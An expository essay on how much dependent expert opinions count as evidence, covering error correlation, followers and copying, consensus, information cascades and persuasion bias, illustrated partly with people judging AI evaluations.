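A small case shows how strange the answer can be. Three experts estimate what percentage of a set of tasks an AI system can complete. A published test found 40%. The first expert ran another test of the same size, got 60% and averaged the two results to reach 50%. The second ran a test that gave 80%, and so says 60%. The third has only read the published test and says 40%. The average of the three opinions is 50%, but the average of the three tests is 60%. To recover the 60% from the opinions alone, one has to count the third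 expert negatively:

(2 × 50 + 2 × 60 − 40) / 3 = 60

The first two opinions already include the published test twice, and subtracting the third opinion removes the extra copy. It doesn't mean the third expert made a mistake. If the published figure, and therefore the third opinion, had been 46% while the first two experts still said 50% and 60%, the private tests must have come out lower, and the right answer would have gone down to 58%.

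The ceiling of 1/ρ limits how accurate the average of the experts' estimates can be, but not how much evidence the experts have seen between them. Suppose ten experts each base an estimate on 100 equally informative test results, 20 shared by all and 80 seen by no one else. Their error correlation is 0.2, and the average of their estimates is as accurate as an average of about 357 independent results, though together they have seen 820. With 1,000 experts, the average of the estimates would match an average of about 498 independent results, though the experts would have seen 80,020.

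The average does badly because it counts the 20 shared results once for every expert, as if each had found them separately. Someone who also knew those results could subtract them from each estimate and recover what each expert had found alone. So asking experts what they know that others don't can be more informative than asking another hundred for their conclusions. This would not help with the experts who relayed a single experiment, because they have no findings of their own to report.

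### Errors that offset one another

Dependence can also make a group more accurate, if the same circumstances push one expert's estimate too high and another's too low. Suppose two laboratories test an AI system, and one counts every ambiguous answer as correct while the other counts it as wrong. If a test contains unusually many ambiguous answers, the first laboratory's score will be too high and the second's too low, but their average will hardly change. If their errors have a correlation of −0.5, the two laboratories are equivalent under the formula to 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 independent ones.

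Kaniovski (2008) proves a similar result for juries of equally competent members. Negative correlation makes the jury more reliable, and positive correlation makes it less reliable. With positive correlation, adding members can make the jury less reliable until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more improves it. So a larger panel can be less reliable than a smaller one at the sizes of most real panels.

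The errors of every pair of experts can be strongly negatively correlated only in a small group. If the first expert's errors are opposite to the second's, and the second's are opposite to the third's, then the first and third will tend to err together. Among ten experts, if every pair has the same correlation, it can't be lower than about −0.11. A survey organiser can still benefit from negative correlation by recruiting people with opposing assumptions, although they may agree less often than people from one school of thought.

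### When one source is better than two

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the idea that varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than similar evidence does. It has exceptions when nobody knows how reliable the sources are. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, reviews a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. If such a source gives the same answer twice, it is less likely to be answering at random, which makes both answers more believable.

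Two yeses from one source can be stronger evidence than one yes from each of two separate sources. Suppose each source has a 20% chance of being reliable. A reliable source is always right, and an unreliable one has a 20% chance of saying yes each time, independently, whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, a single source says yes twice with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 23.2%. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source can say yes, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.2², or 3.2%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7.25, compared with (0.36/0.16)², or about 5.1, for two separate sources that each say yes once. A claim that started at 20% probability rises to 64% with one source and 56% with two.

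In this model, two yeses from one source are stronger evidence than one yes from each of two sources only when a source is probably unreliable and an unreliable source is unlikely to say yes at random. If each source has a 60% chance of being reliable, two yeses from one source have a likelihood ratio of 38.5, compared with about 72 for one yes from each of two sources. The single source also loses its advantage if unreliable sources say yes at least half the time, because a second yes then does little to show that the source is reliable.

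The exceptions also depend on how a model defines an unreliable source. François Claveau replaced the random source with a broken one that always gives the same answer. Repeating a test on a broken instrument can't reveal the fault, and in his model two fully independent sources always support the claim more than one source does. But when sources were partly independent, Claveau found cases where making them more independent lowered the probability of the claim. Landes argues that these exceptions come from measuring partial independence inconsistently, and they disappear under his simpler measure. Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions remain, as do similar ones in a model by Barbara Osimani and Landes in which unreliable sources are biased towards answering yes.

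For AI, these models support repeating a test whose results might be mostly noise, but they give little support to counting many endorsements of one result. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the source produces a new answer each time, and that answer could have come out differently. Ten people quoting one published result don't produce any new answers. If the worry is that a company has a constant bias, repeating its own claims doesn't make it more credible either, because a biased company would have repeated them anyway.

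### How dependent real experts are

To measure error correlation, a researcher needs experts who have answered many questions with known answers. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used data from 28 expert panels run by Delft University of Technology, each of which had answered some of these questions in addition to the questions of interest. They recorded only whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the true value, then tested whether the pattern was plausible if the experts were independent.

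Kallen and Cooke rejected independence at the usual 5% level in about half of the panels, and remarked that many people would have expected more. But the panels that appeared independent had mostly answered few questions. Nine of the ten tested panels with at least 20 known answers failed the test of independence, compared with three of the 16 with fewer. Kallen and Cooke noticed this pattern, and the most likely explanation is that the test often misses dependence when it has few answers.

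One of the panels had eight experts, in a study of dispersion for European and American nuclear safety authorities. On ten of the 23 questions with known answers, all eight erred in the same direction. If they had been independent, and each had overestimated as often as they actually did, we would expect that on fewer than one of the 23 questions. The average correlation between pairs was 0.55, which would make the eight experts worth 1.6 independent ones. For five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents, the average correlation was 0.32, which would make them worth 2.2 independent managers.

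These effective numbers may be too high, because Kallen and Cooke's correlations ignore the size of the errors. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a correlation of 0.55 between the directions of the errors corresponds to one of about 0.76 between the errors themselves. The eight nuclear experts would then count as only 1.3 independent experts. However, Kallen and Cooke chose the two panels to illustrate a method, so the panels don't show what is typical.

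Other published correlations are higher but measure something else. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.60. The paper also reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

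Using these as values of ρ would be a mistake, because experts' judgements can be highly correlated when their errors are not. If the true values vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 30 points, and two experts make unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 10, their judgements will correlate at 0.9 because both are tracking the truth. They still count as two independent experts.

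Broomell and Budescu also model what makes judges' opinions correlate, and find that the most important factor is the correlation between the clues the judges use. If one expert judges AI progress entirely by a mathematics test and another entirely by a programming test, and scores on the two tests correlate at 0.8, the experts' judgements will also correlate at 0.8, even if the experts have never heard of each other. Using different data makes experts less dependent only if the data could have supported different conclusions.

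In this model, careless judges' errors are less correlated because random slips have nothing in common. A low error correlation is therefore not always a good sign, and readers have to consider the effective number of experts alongside their individual accuracy. Ten independent experts with a typical error of 40 points are no better than an effective two and a half with a typical error of 20, provided that none of them is biased.

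For AI experts, the data needed to estimate ρ barely exist. Even the AI benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament probably depended on a single surprise. Most mathematical methods for combining expert opinions ignore the problem and assume that the experts are independent, according to *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017).

### Experts who talk to one another

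All the calculations so far require knowing who relied on what. One way to represent this is a Bayesian network. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and a table gives each item's probability for every combination of its causes. With the network for Alex and Jessie, anyone can calculate how much a shared weather report reduces the value of their agreement. Pilditch and colleagues argue that the method fails when people also respond to one another.

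Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who hears from Alex and Jessie and then tells us that a storm is coming. We don't hear from the other two. In the network, they assume Danny has a 70% chance of predicting a storm if both friends predicted one, 50% if only one did and 30% if neither did. His prediction then raises the chance of a storm from 50% to about 57%, whether Alex and Jessie heard separate reports or the same one.

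They attribute this to using the same table for Danny in both cases, but it also depends on the numbers in the table. Danny's chance of predicting a storm rises by 20 percentage points for each friend who predicts one, so only the average number of such friends matters. If he predicted a storm only when both friends did, his prediction would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 with separate reports and 3.25 with a shared one, even though his table would be the same in both cases. A network can therefore sometimes show dependence that Danny has overlooked.

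This correction doesn't answer their deeper objection. Danny may have asked his friends where they got their information, and discounted their agreement if they had heard the same report. If he did, we would be wrong to discount it again. The table has to describe what Danny actually does, and we can't learn that from the network. We also can't use the network to work out how much he should have discounted, because it represents our beliefs about him, while he is forming his own beliefs about the others.

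In larger groups, outsiders rarely know who has spoken to whom, and the calculations soon become too big to do exactly. Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent two researchers who influence each other. Simulations of social networks often get around this by treating everyone a person hears from as independent, so the simulated people count the same evidence more than once and become too confident.

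AI researchers argue with one another constantly, so nobody is likely to map the full network behind a survey or an open letter. The effective-number formula is easier to use, but it replaces the network with a single correlation, ρ, that someone has to guess. Readers can at least try several values. If a conclusion needs the equivalent of 50 independent experts, it lacks enough support at any ρ above 0.02, no matter how many people signed.

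## When an endorser who relies on others still adds evidence

An error correlation describes a group on average, so an outsider can't use it to decide what to make of one expert who openly relies on another. Philosophers have used small examples to argue about that question. In an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, a student stuck on a logic exam decides to cheat. Three classmates who are about equally good at logic sit nearby. Anna has answered "false", while Beth and Chad have answered "true". The student should answer "true", unless he saw Chad copy from Beth.

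Suppose "true" and "false" were equally likely initially, and Anna and Beth are each right five times out of six. Beth's answer has a likelihood ratio of 5 and Anna's has a ratio of 1/5, so they cancel and leave the probability of "true" at 50%. Any change from 50% must then come from Chad's answer.

### Followers who add nothing

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson should side with whichever expert has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. To find out how much evidence a follower's endorsement adds, he splits the likelihood ratio of the two endorsements into one ratio for the guru and another for the follower.

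ratio for both = leader's ratio × follower's ratio

follower's ratio = P(follower endorses, if the leader does and the claim is true) ÷ P(follower endorses, if the leader does and the claim is false)

A blind follower always agrees with the leader, whether the leader is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the follower's ratio is 1. Adding a thousand blind followers therefore leaves the odds unchanged.

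A follower who doesn't follow blindly can also add no evidence. If a follower adopts the leader's view 80% of the time, whether the leader is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is again 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In one of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad sometimes disagrees with Beth, and he is right 72% of the time. But when he agrees with her, we learn only that he didn't roll a six.

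An endorser adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The endorser may have formed his view without relying on the leader, like a second eyewitness or a scientist who ran a separate experiment. Or he may have listened to the leader's reasons, thought of objections that the leader never considered, and found that the reasons still hold.

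A few independent judges can therefore outweigh a larger group. If Beth and ten students who copied her all answer "true", and two equally good students who worked alone answer "false", the odds of "true" are 5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. In Goldman's own example, he would not tell a layperson to believe scientific creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on the leaders of their movement.

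Laypeople rarely know who copied whom, so their default assumption matters. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople may treat experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman disagrees, because a third expert has very often influenced both of the experts being compared. But he thinks laypeople may be entitled to presume some independence among scientists, who are supposed to criticise one another's views. The strength of that presumption depends on how much scientists in the field actually do so.

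### Choosing whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that endorsements that depend on others can still add evidence. He says that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. He developed his alternative in a 2012 book, which Alexandra (2014) reviews in *What to Believe Now*. The alternative relies on what Coady calls meta-expertise, the ability to tell who the experts are. Suppose most climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet only because a few colleagues say so. They are still good judges of which colleagues to believe, so their choice gives us a reason to believe those colleagues too. Alexandra finds this persuasive.

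In the exam example, suppose one of Anna and Beth is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the cheat doesn't know which is which. Chad has sat through classes with both of them and can pick the better one 80% of the time. He copies Beth's answer without reading the question.

If Beth is the better student, she is right and Anna wrong on 36% of questions, and the reverse happens on 6%. So when the two disagree, the better student is right about 86% of the time and the weaker one about 14%. Chad's choice makes it 80% likely that Beth is the better student, which gives

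probability of "true" = 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 14% ≈ 71%

Coady is right that a copied answer can add evidence, and here it adds a good deal. But if many more classmates independently judged Anna and Beth and chose Beth, the probability that Beth's answer is right could never pass 86%, because even the better student makes mistakes. And if they all chose Beth because she won last year's logic prize, their choices would add little to the evidence from the prize.

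The result is consistent with Goldman's formula. In this version, Chad copies Beth 71% of the time when she is right and 29% of the time when she is wrong, a ratio of about 2.5. Alexandra still calls the climate scientists non-discriminating reflectors, but followers who choose their leaders well do discriminate by Goldman's definition.

In another of Goldman's examples, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four accepted it uncritically. Coady replies that people tend to pass on the rumours they find plausible, so a rumour normally becomes more credible as it spreads. If each person passes on 60% of the true rumours they hear and 40% of the false ones, a rumour that five people in turn have passed on has a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Alexandra objects that a rumour may seem plausible because it fits a group's prejudices, as the blood libel did among antisemites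 in medieval Europe, and then people pass on false rumours as readily as true ones. Alexandra grants that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate over time. Colleagues have a stake in the truth, some of them know relevant facts, and they remember who misled them before.

### Followers who check their source

The philosopher Adam Elga calls it "completely uncontroversial" that an outside opinion should count only to the extent that it is independent of opinions already counted. Jennifer Lackey rejected this in 2013, in an argument that Barnett sets out and answers. Lackey distinguishes followers who simply repeat a source from those who rely on it autonomously. An autonomous follower assesses how reliable the source is, watches for signs that it is wrong, and compares its claims with what he already believes. Lackey argues that if Chad relied on Beth in this way,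 his agreement supports her answer even though he got it from her.

Lackey agrees that Chad adds no evidence if he just parrots Beth, but she attributes this to his irrationality, since he would have copied Beth however unreliable she was. That means he isn't her epistemic peer, someone with equally good evidence and judgement, and the principle Lackey is attacking concerns only peers. So she thinks we can explain why parroted agreement doesn't count without a special rule about dependence.

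Barnett supposes that Chad has a 50% chance of catching a mistake in the answer he copies from Beth. If he never changes a correct answer, he agrees with Beth every time she is right and half the time she is wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

| How Chad arrives at Beth's answer | Chad's likelihood ratio | Probability of "true", with Anna against |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it blindly | 1 | 50% |
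| Copies it unless he rolls a six | 1 | 50% |
| Copies it after a check that catches half of all mistakes | 2 | 67% |
| Works alone and is as good as Beth | 5 | 83% |

When Chad checks Beth's work instead of working alone, he is right more often (92% of the time), but his agreement with her is weaker evidence. His disagreement would have been stronger evidence than anyone else's, because he changes an answer only when he has found a mistake.

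Barnett accepts Lackey's point about checking but thinks we still need a rule about dependence. Someone who copies another person's judgments is exactly as accurate as that person, so if peers are people who are equally accurate, Chad is still Beth's peer and his irrationality doesn't settle the matter. Barnett also describes a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time and nobody ever misapplies it. Dawn says a passing chicken is female and the millions say it is male. Barnett argues that the odds are even, because one method has failed on this chicken and both were equally likely to fail, so the millions count as one judge even if they have never met.

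His explanation is that nobody needed to ask more than one of them. According to Barnett, one opinion depends completely on another if, before hearing either, we know that we could predict the second with certainty from the first. This also applies when Chad checks Beth's reputation instead of her answer. If we don't know what he concluded about her, his copying tells us that he thinks well of her, which is evidence. If we already know that, the copying adds no further evidence.

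Predictability works less well as a test for the Chad who rolls a die, because nobody can predict his answer and it is still worthless as evidence. Barnett has to explain that case as a mixture of dependence and unreliability, whereas Goldman's ratio gives the right result on its own. But outsiders seldom have the numbers to calculate Goldman's ratio, while they can often tell whether an endorsement was predictable.

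Barnett adds that dependence is a property of opinions, not of people. If Chad copies Beth whenever she is very confident and works the problem out himself otherwise, his agreement adds evidence only when she is less confident.

### Copying a conclusion and checking the evidence

Researchers do something like Chad's double-checking when they read a colleague's paper. Suppose a study has a 30% chance of a fatal flaw, and a reader catches such flaws 80% of the time and never rejects a sound study. Of 1,000 such studies, 300 are flawed, and the reader approves 60 of those along with all 700 sound ones. So 60 of the 760 approved studies are flawed, which means the reader's approval lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 8%.

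A second reader who is equally good, and whose oversights are unrelated to the first reader's, would miss 12 of the remaining 60 flaws. A third would miss two or three of those 12, which leaves a chance of about 0.3%. After n approving readers,

chance of a flaw = (0.3 × 0.2ⁿ) / (0.3 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.7)

The chance stays at 8% no matter how many people adopt the first reader's verdict. It also stays at 8% if people read the paper separately but miss the same flaws, perhaps because they all learned to check papers from the same textbook.

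Some flaws are also invisible to every reader. A paper may give no sign that someone mislabelled a data file, or that the researchers ran the experiment five times and reported only the best result. If half of all fatal flaws are like this, 150 of the 1,000 studies have a flaw that no reader can catch. Even if readers reject every other flawed study, 150 of the remaining 850, or about 18%, are still flawed.

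| Approving readers | Chance of a flaw, if oversights are unrelated | If all readers miss the same flaws | If half of all flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 8% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 8% | 18% |

Careful readers can show that a study is sound, but a sound study can still reach a false conclusion by bad luck. Suppose a sound study would raise the probability of some claim from 20% to 70%, and a flawed one would leave it at 20%. If the study has a 70% chance of being sound, the claim's probability before anyone has read the study is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20%, or 55%. One approving reader raises that to 66%, and three raise it to almost 70%. More approvals can't raise it past 70%, and the same kind of limit applied to the endorsers who relayed a single experiment. A second sound study of the same strength, with new data, would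 raise the probability from 70% to about 96%.

Another reader helps if people doubt that the researchers did the work properly. But once three good readers have approved the paper, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the evidence itself, and only new evidence, such as another study, can reduce it.

Barnett applies the same reasoning to arguments. Suppose Beth has an argument for her answer and it convinces Chad. His agreement adds a lot of evidence if a bad argument probably wouldn't have convinced him, and very little if Beth is so charismatic that he would have accepted any argument from her. Hinton's agreement with Christiano about timing therefore adds evidence to the extent that weaker lectures would not have convinced him.

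### When a consensus is a sign of knowledge

According to the argument from common consent, so many people have believed in God that God probably exists. Barnett quotes Thomas Kelly, a philosopher who has written about this argument, as saying that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Most believers learned their religion from their parents, so the number who reached the belief on their own is much smaller than the number who hold it. The argument would be stronger if societies that had never been in contact had all come to believe in God. Even then, some feature of human psychology might have led them all to the belief whether or not it was true, and they would be like the millions who judge chickens by their strut.

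In 2003 the philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed that a consensus is a sign of knowledge when shared knowledge best explains it. He looked for uncoerced agreement from a large, diverse group, since pressure or a common background could produce a consensus on something false.

Even moderate pressure to agree makes endorsements much weaker evidence. Suppose ten independent experts are each right 70% of the time, but half of those who would reject a claim endorse it anyway to avoid trouble. An expert then endorses 85% of true claims and 65% of false ones, so each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 instead of 2.3. Ten endorsements have a combined ratio of about 15, compared with 4,784 without the pressure. A rejection is still as strong as before, because the experts now reject 15% of true claims and 35% of false ones, and 15/35 is the same 3/7 ratio. If seven endorse the claim and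 three reject it, the rejections slightly outweigh the endorsements.

Money can have a similar effect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Suppose half of the drugs in each group deserved an unfavourable conclusion. Then at least 90% of the deserving drugs in the company-sponsored studies did not receive one, so the lack of an unfavourable conclusion in such a study has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.1 in the drug's favour. For the nonprofit studies, the ratio could be as high as 4.2. The comparison is unfair to the companies if they sponsored research on better drugs.

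Differences among experts matter only if they could affect the answer, so a mix of nationalities helps little if everyone learned the same methods. Goldman points out that authorities in a field certify newcomers who have mastered its accepted methods and know what the authorities regard as its fundamental facts. Some of the agreement among qualified experts on those fundamentals is therefore a condition of becoming qualified. The most useful differences are in what people get wrong, as with the two laboratories whose errors offset each other. In Barnett's version, Beth and Chad have complementary skills, so they rarely agree on a wrong answer.

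Experts who want to be right have a reason to rely on others. In another of Barnett's examples, a student waits for three friends to answer separately, then adopts the majority's answer. If each friend is right five times out of six, she is right about 93% of the time, which makes her the most accurate of the four. But anyone who has seen the other three answers learns nothing from hers. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues, for a related reason, that laypeople are better served when experts think for themselves, even though each expert might do better by deferring to colleagues.

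Dellsén has also asked whether a consensus with some dissent can be stronger evidence than unanimity. It can, if outsiders don't know whether the experts are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ten experts are independent, in which case each is right 70% of the time. Otherwise, one expert is right 70% of the time and the other nine copy that expert's answer, but each copier has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer for no good reason. The probability of a claim that starts at 20% then changes as follows.

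| Experts for and against | Probability, if they are known to be independent | Probability, if they may be copying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 99.9% | 39% |
| 9 to 1 | 99.5% | 46% |
| 8 to 2 | 98% | 63% |
| 7 to 3 | 88% | 77% |
| 6 to 4 | 58% | 57% |

When ten experts may be copying, a claim gets the most support if seven endorse it and three dissent. Copiers would usually all agree, so unanimity makes outsiders suspect that they are hearing one opinion ten times. Three dissenters are unlikely among copiers but normal among independent experts, so their dissent makes the seven endorsements more credible. A fourth dissenter would weaken the case, because losing another endorsement matters more than the added evidence of independence.

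This is not a reason to welcome dissent for its own sake. If a company pays three of ten experts to disagree, the other seven are no more independent than before. Similarly, when someone who disputes every consensus disputes this one, that doesn't show that the experts who agree thought for themselves.

### Rerunning, reading and trusting an AI evaluation

Suppose a company reports that its new AI model can solve a set of hard programming problems, and three outside researchers endorse the result. One trusts the author, one has read the paper, and one has rerun the evaluation. As in the earlier example, the evaluation has a 30% chance of a fatal flaw, and half of such flaws can't be detected from the paper. The rerun catches 80% of each kind of flaw.

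If only the researcher who trusts the author had endorsed the result, the chance of a flaw would still be 30%. With only the reader's endorsement it would be about 20%, and with only the rerun about 8%. When all three endorse the result, the chance is about 5%, provided the reader's oversights are unrelated to those of the person who reran it. A second equally good and independent rerun would cut it to about 1%, while a hundred more readers would cut it to about 4% at best.

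A rerun can reveal a mistake only if it changes whatever might have gone wrong. If the company trained the model on the test problems, for instance, the rerun would need new problems of similar difficulty.

The researcher who trusts the author may still add evidence if he is selective, as Chad was when he chose between Anna and Beth. His endorsement would be informative if he had worked with several evaluation teams and vouched for only one. People would learn nothing new from it if they already knew his opinion of the team. If he also reran a different company's evaluation himself last month, his word on that result deserves much more weight than his word on this one.

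## How experts come to repeat one another

In the exam example, Chad copied Beth because he couldn't answer the question himself. But experts who have their own evidence and reason well can also end up repeating one another. Economists call this an information cascade, a sequence in which each person follows earlier choices and ignores their own information, so later agreement adds no new evidence. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently explained how this happens.

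### How a cascade starts

Suppose experts announce in turn whether they accept a claim that is as likely to be true as false. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They hear the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. If the evidence an expert knows about is evenly balanced, they follow their own piece.

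The first expert has only their own evidence, so they follow it. Suppose they accept the claim. If the second expert's evidence also supports the claim, they accept it too. If it counts against the claim, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the second expert follows their own and rejects the claim. Either way, everyone listening can tell what evidence the second expert had.

If the first two experts both accept the claim, the third knows of two pieces of evidence in favour. Even if the third expert's own evidence is against it, the odds are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7, or 7 to 3 in favour, so they accept the claim anyway. They would also accept it if their evidence were in favour, so nobody learns anything from their announcement. This puts the fourth expert in the same position as the third, and so on for everyone after that. If the first two experts disagree, their announcements cancel out and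 the third is in the same position as the first.

The first two experts are both right with probability 0.7², or 49%, and both wrong with probability 0.3², or 9%. The other 42% of the time they disagree, and the process restarts with the next pair.

chance that a cascade is wrong = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%

Cascades start quickly, with a 58% chance that one has begun after two experts and about a 99% chance after ten. Once one has begun, the agreement of a thousand followers has the same likelihood ratio as two pieces of evidence, (7/3)², or about 5.4. A 6 to 4 split among ten independent judges has the same ratio. If the cascade is wrong, about 700 of the thousand followers have private evidence against the claim they endorse.

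The result depends on how people settle ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that an undecided person tosses a coin, which makes about 24.7% of cascades wrong. The second expert then sometimes agrees with the first despite having contrary evidence, and nobody else can tell when this has happened. The followers' likelihood ratio drops to about 3, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one independent piece but weaker than two.

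Banerjee gives an example in which almost everyone has evidence against the choice they make. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and restaurant A starts with a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people have evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A chooses first and picks A. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, so she goes by the starting odds and also picks A. Everyone else then does the same. If she had followed only her own evidence, the third person would have known about it and chosen B, and so would everyone after that. Banerjee therefore suggests that people may be better off if the first few have to choose without seeing the others' choices.

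Bikhchandani and colleagues apply the idea to their own profession. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it too. A third referee who learns of both rejections should lean further that way, so three rejections may reflect little more than one referee's opinion.

A cascade can also start with a single expert, if that expert is more accurate than the rest. Suppose the first expert is right 80% of the time and everyone else 70%. Each later expert should then follow the first, even if their own evidence disagrees. The group is therefore wrong 20% of the time. If the first expert were also right 70% of the time, the group would be wrong only 15.5% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it may be better for the least accurate people to decide first, although they doubt that this order would arise by itself.

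### What breaks a cascade

Even a very large cascade can break easily. Suppose a thousand experts have endorsed a claim when a laboratory publishes a test result against it. The test is right 70% of the time, no more often than any one expert's evidence, but its result cancels one of the two pieces of evidence that started the cascade. The next expert with private evidence against the claim now finds the total evidence balanced, follows their own evidence, and rejects the claim, so announcements are informative again.

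A few public results can make a group much more likely to settle on the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time, the group has an 81% chance of having done so by the thousandth person. That chance rises to 86% if an average of one public result appears along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten. But a weak public result that appears before anyone has spoken can leave some people worse off, because the first few choices then reveal less about what the people making them privately knew.

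An expert with unusually good evidence can also break a cascade. Someone whose evidence is right 90% of the time should trust it over a thousand followers, because the followers together count for only as much as two pieces of evidence that are each right 70% of the time.

This kind of cascade can happen only when people announce just a yes or a no. If the third expert gave a probability instead, they would say 70% if their evidence was against the claim and 93% if it was in favour, so listeners could tell which way the evidence pointed. Giving reasons would have the same effect. The model therefore fits the signatures on an open letter better than it fits published research, where experts show their data. But it can also apply to research when people pass on only the conclusions.

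In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) review the theory that followed and report that cascades lead to inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 with two urns. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse. The experimenters rolled a die to choose an urn, and then six participants in turn privately drew a ball, put it back and announced which urn they thought it was. They earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in 41 (73%) of the 56 rounds in which the earlier announcements made one possible. Because each draw matched the chosen urn only two-thirds of the time, the theory implies that about 20% of cascades will be wrong if people settle ties by their own draw.

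People may join a cascade without reasoning as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether participants applied Bayes' rule and found little evidence that they did. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated and extended the original experiment and observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming.

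If people rely on their own evidence more than they should, their agreement is stronger evidence for everyone else. Suppose one in ten followers always goes by their own evidence. Among a thousand followers, about 70 will reject the claim if the cascade is wrong, but only about 30 if it is right. Someone who knew how common such people were could tell from the number of rejections whether the cascade was right, and later followers would probably notice and switch sides if it was wrong. Rewarding conformity removes this safeguard, because it gives the 70 a reason to keep quiet.

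### Counting the same opinion again and again

Unlike experts in a cascade, who each speak once, real experts talk repeatedly, so an opinion can come back to the person who first expressed it. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) model people who fail to allow for this repetition. They show that this failure, which they call persuasion bias, makes a person's influence depend on both their accuracy and how well connected they are.

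Suppose ten equally good forecasters estimate how many years it will take AI to reach some milestone. Erin talks to all nine others, who talk only to her. She starts at 5 years and the others each start at 15, so the average is 14. In every round, each forecaster adopts the average of their own latest estimate and the ones they hear.

| Round | Erin's estimate | Each colleague's estimate |
|---|---|---|
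| Start | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 12 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Eventually | 11.4 | 11.4 |

After one round Erin has the correct average, 14. She then moves away from it by treating her colleagues' revised estimates as new information, although half of each comes from her own original guess. When the group finally agrees, that guess has 36% of the weight instead of 10%.

If the forecasters' original errors were unrelated, their unanimous estimate is only as accurate as the average of 5.8 independent forecasters. Adding colleagues who talk only to Erin helps little, because her original guess always has at least a third of the weight in the final estimate. Even a thousand of them would make it only as accurate as the average of about nine independent forecasters. The group would have done better to stop after one round and adopt Erin's estimate of 14.

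Experimental evidence partly fits this model. In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) found that people's influence depended on how many others they listened to, as well as on how many listened to them. Giving extra weight to people who listen to many others can be sensible. After the first round, for example, Erin had heard from everyone, while each of her colleagues had heard only from her.

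### Does seeing other people's estimates help a crowd?

Two well-known experiments seem to disagree about how seeing other people's answers affects a group's estimates. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about subjects such as Swiss geography and crime. The students answered each question five times. Between answers, some saw the other students' estimates or their average, and the rest saw neither. Seeing this information narrowed the range of answers and made the students more confident, but it didn't make the group's estimate more accurate.

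In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger online experiment with 1,360 participants. People made an estimate, saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and revised their own twice. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. In centralised networks, where one person was connected to everyone, the average moved towards that person's estimate, which improved accuracy only if that estimate lay in the direction of the true answer.

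Earlier, three forecasters, A, B and C, guessed 28, 34 and 52 when the true score was 60. Suppose they now discuss their estimates.

| What happens | New estimates | Range | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 28, 34, 52 | 24 | 38 | 22 |
| All move halfway to the average | 33, 36, 45 | 12 | 38 | 22 |
| A and B do so, but C doesn't move | 33, 36, 52 | 19 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
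| B and C move halfway to A | 28, 31, 40 | 12 | 33 | 27 |
| A and B move halfway to C | 40, 43, 52 | 12 | 45 | 15 |

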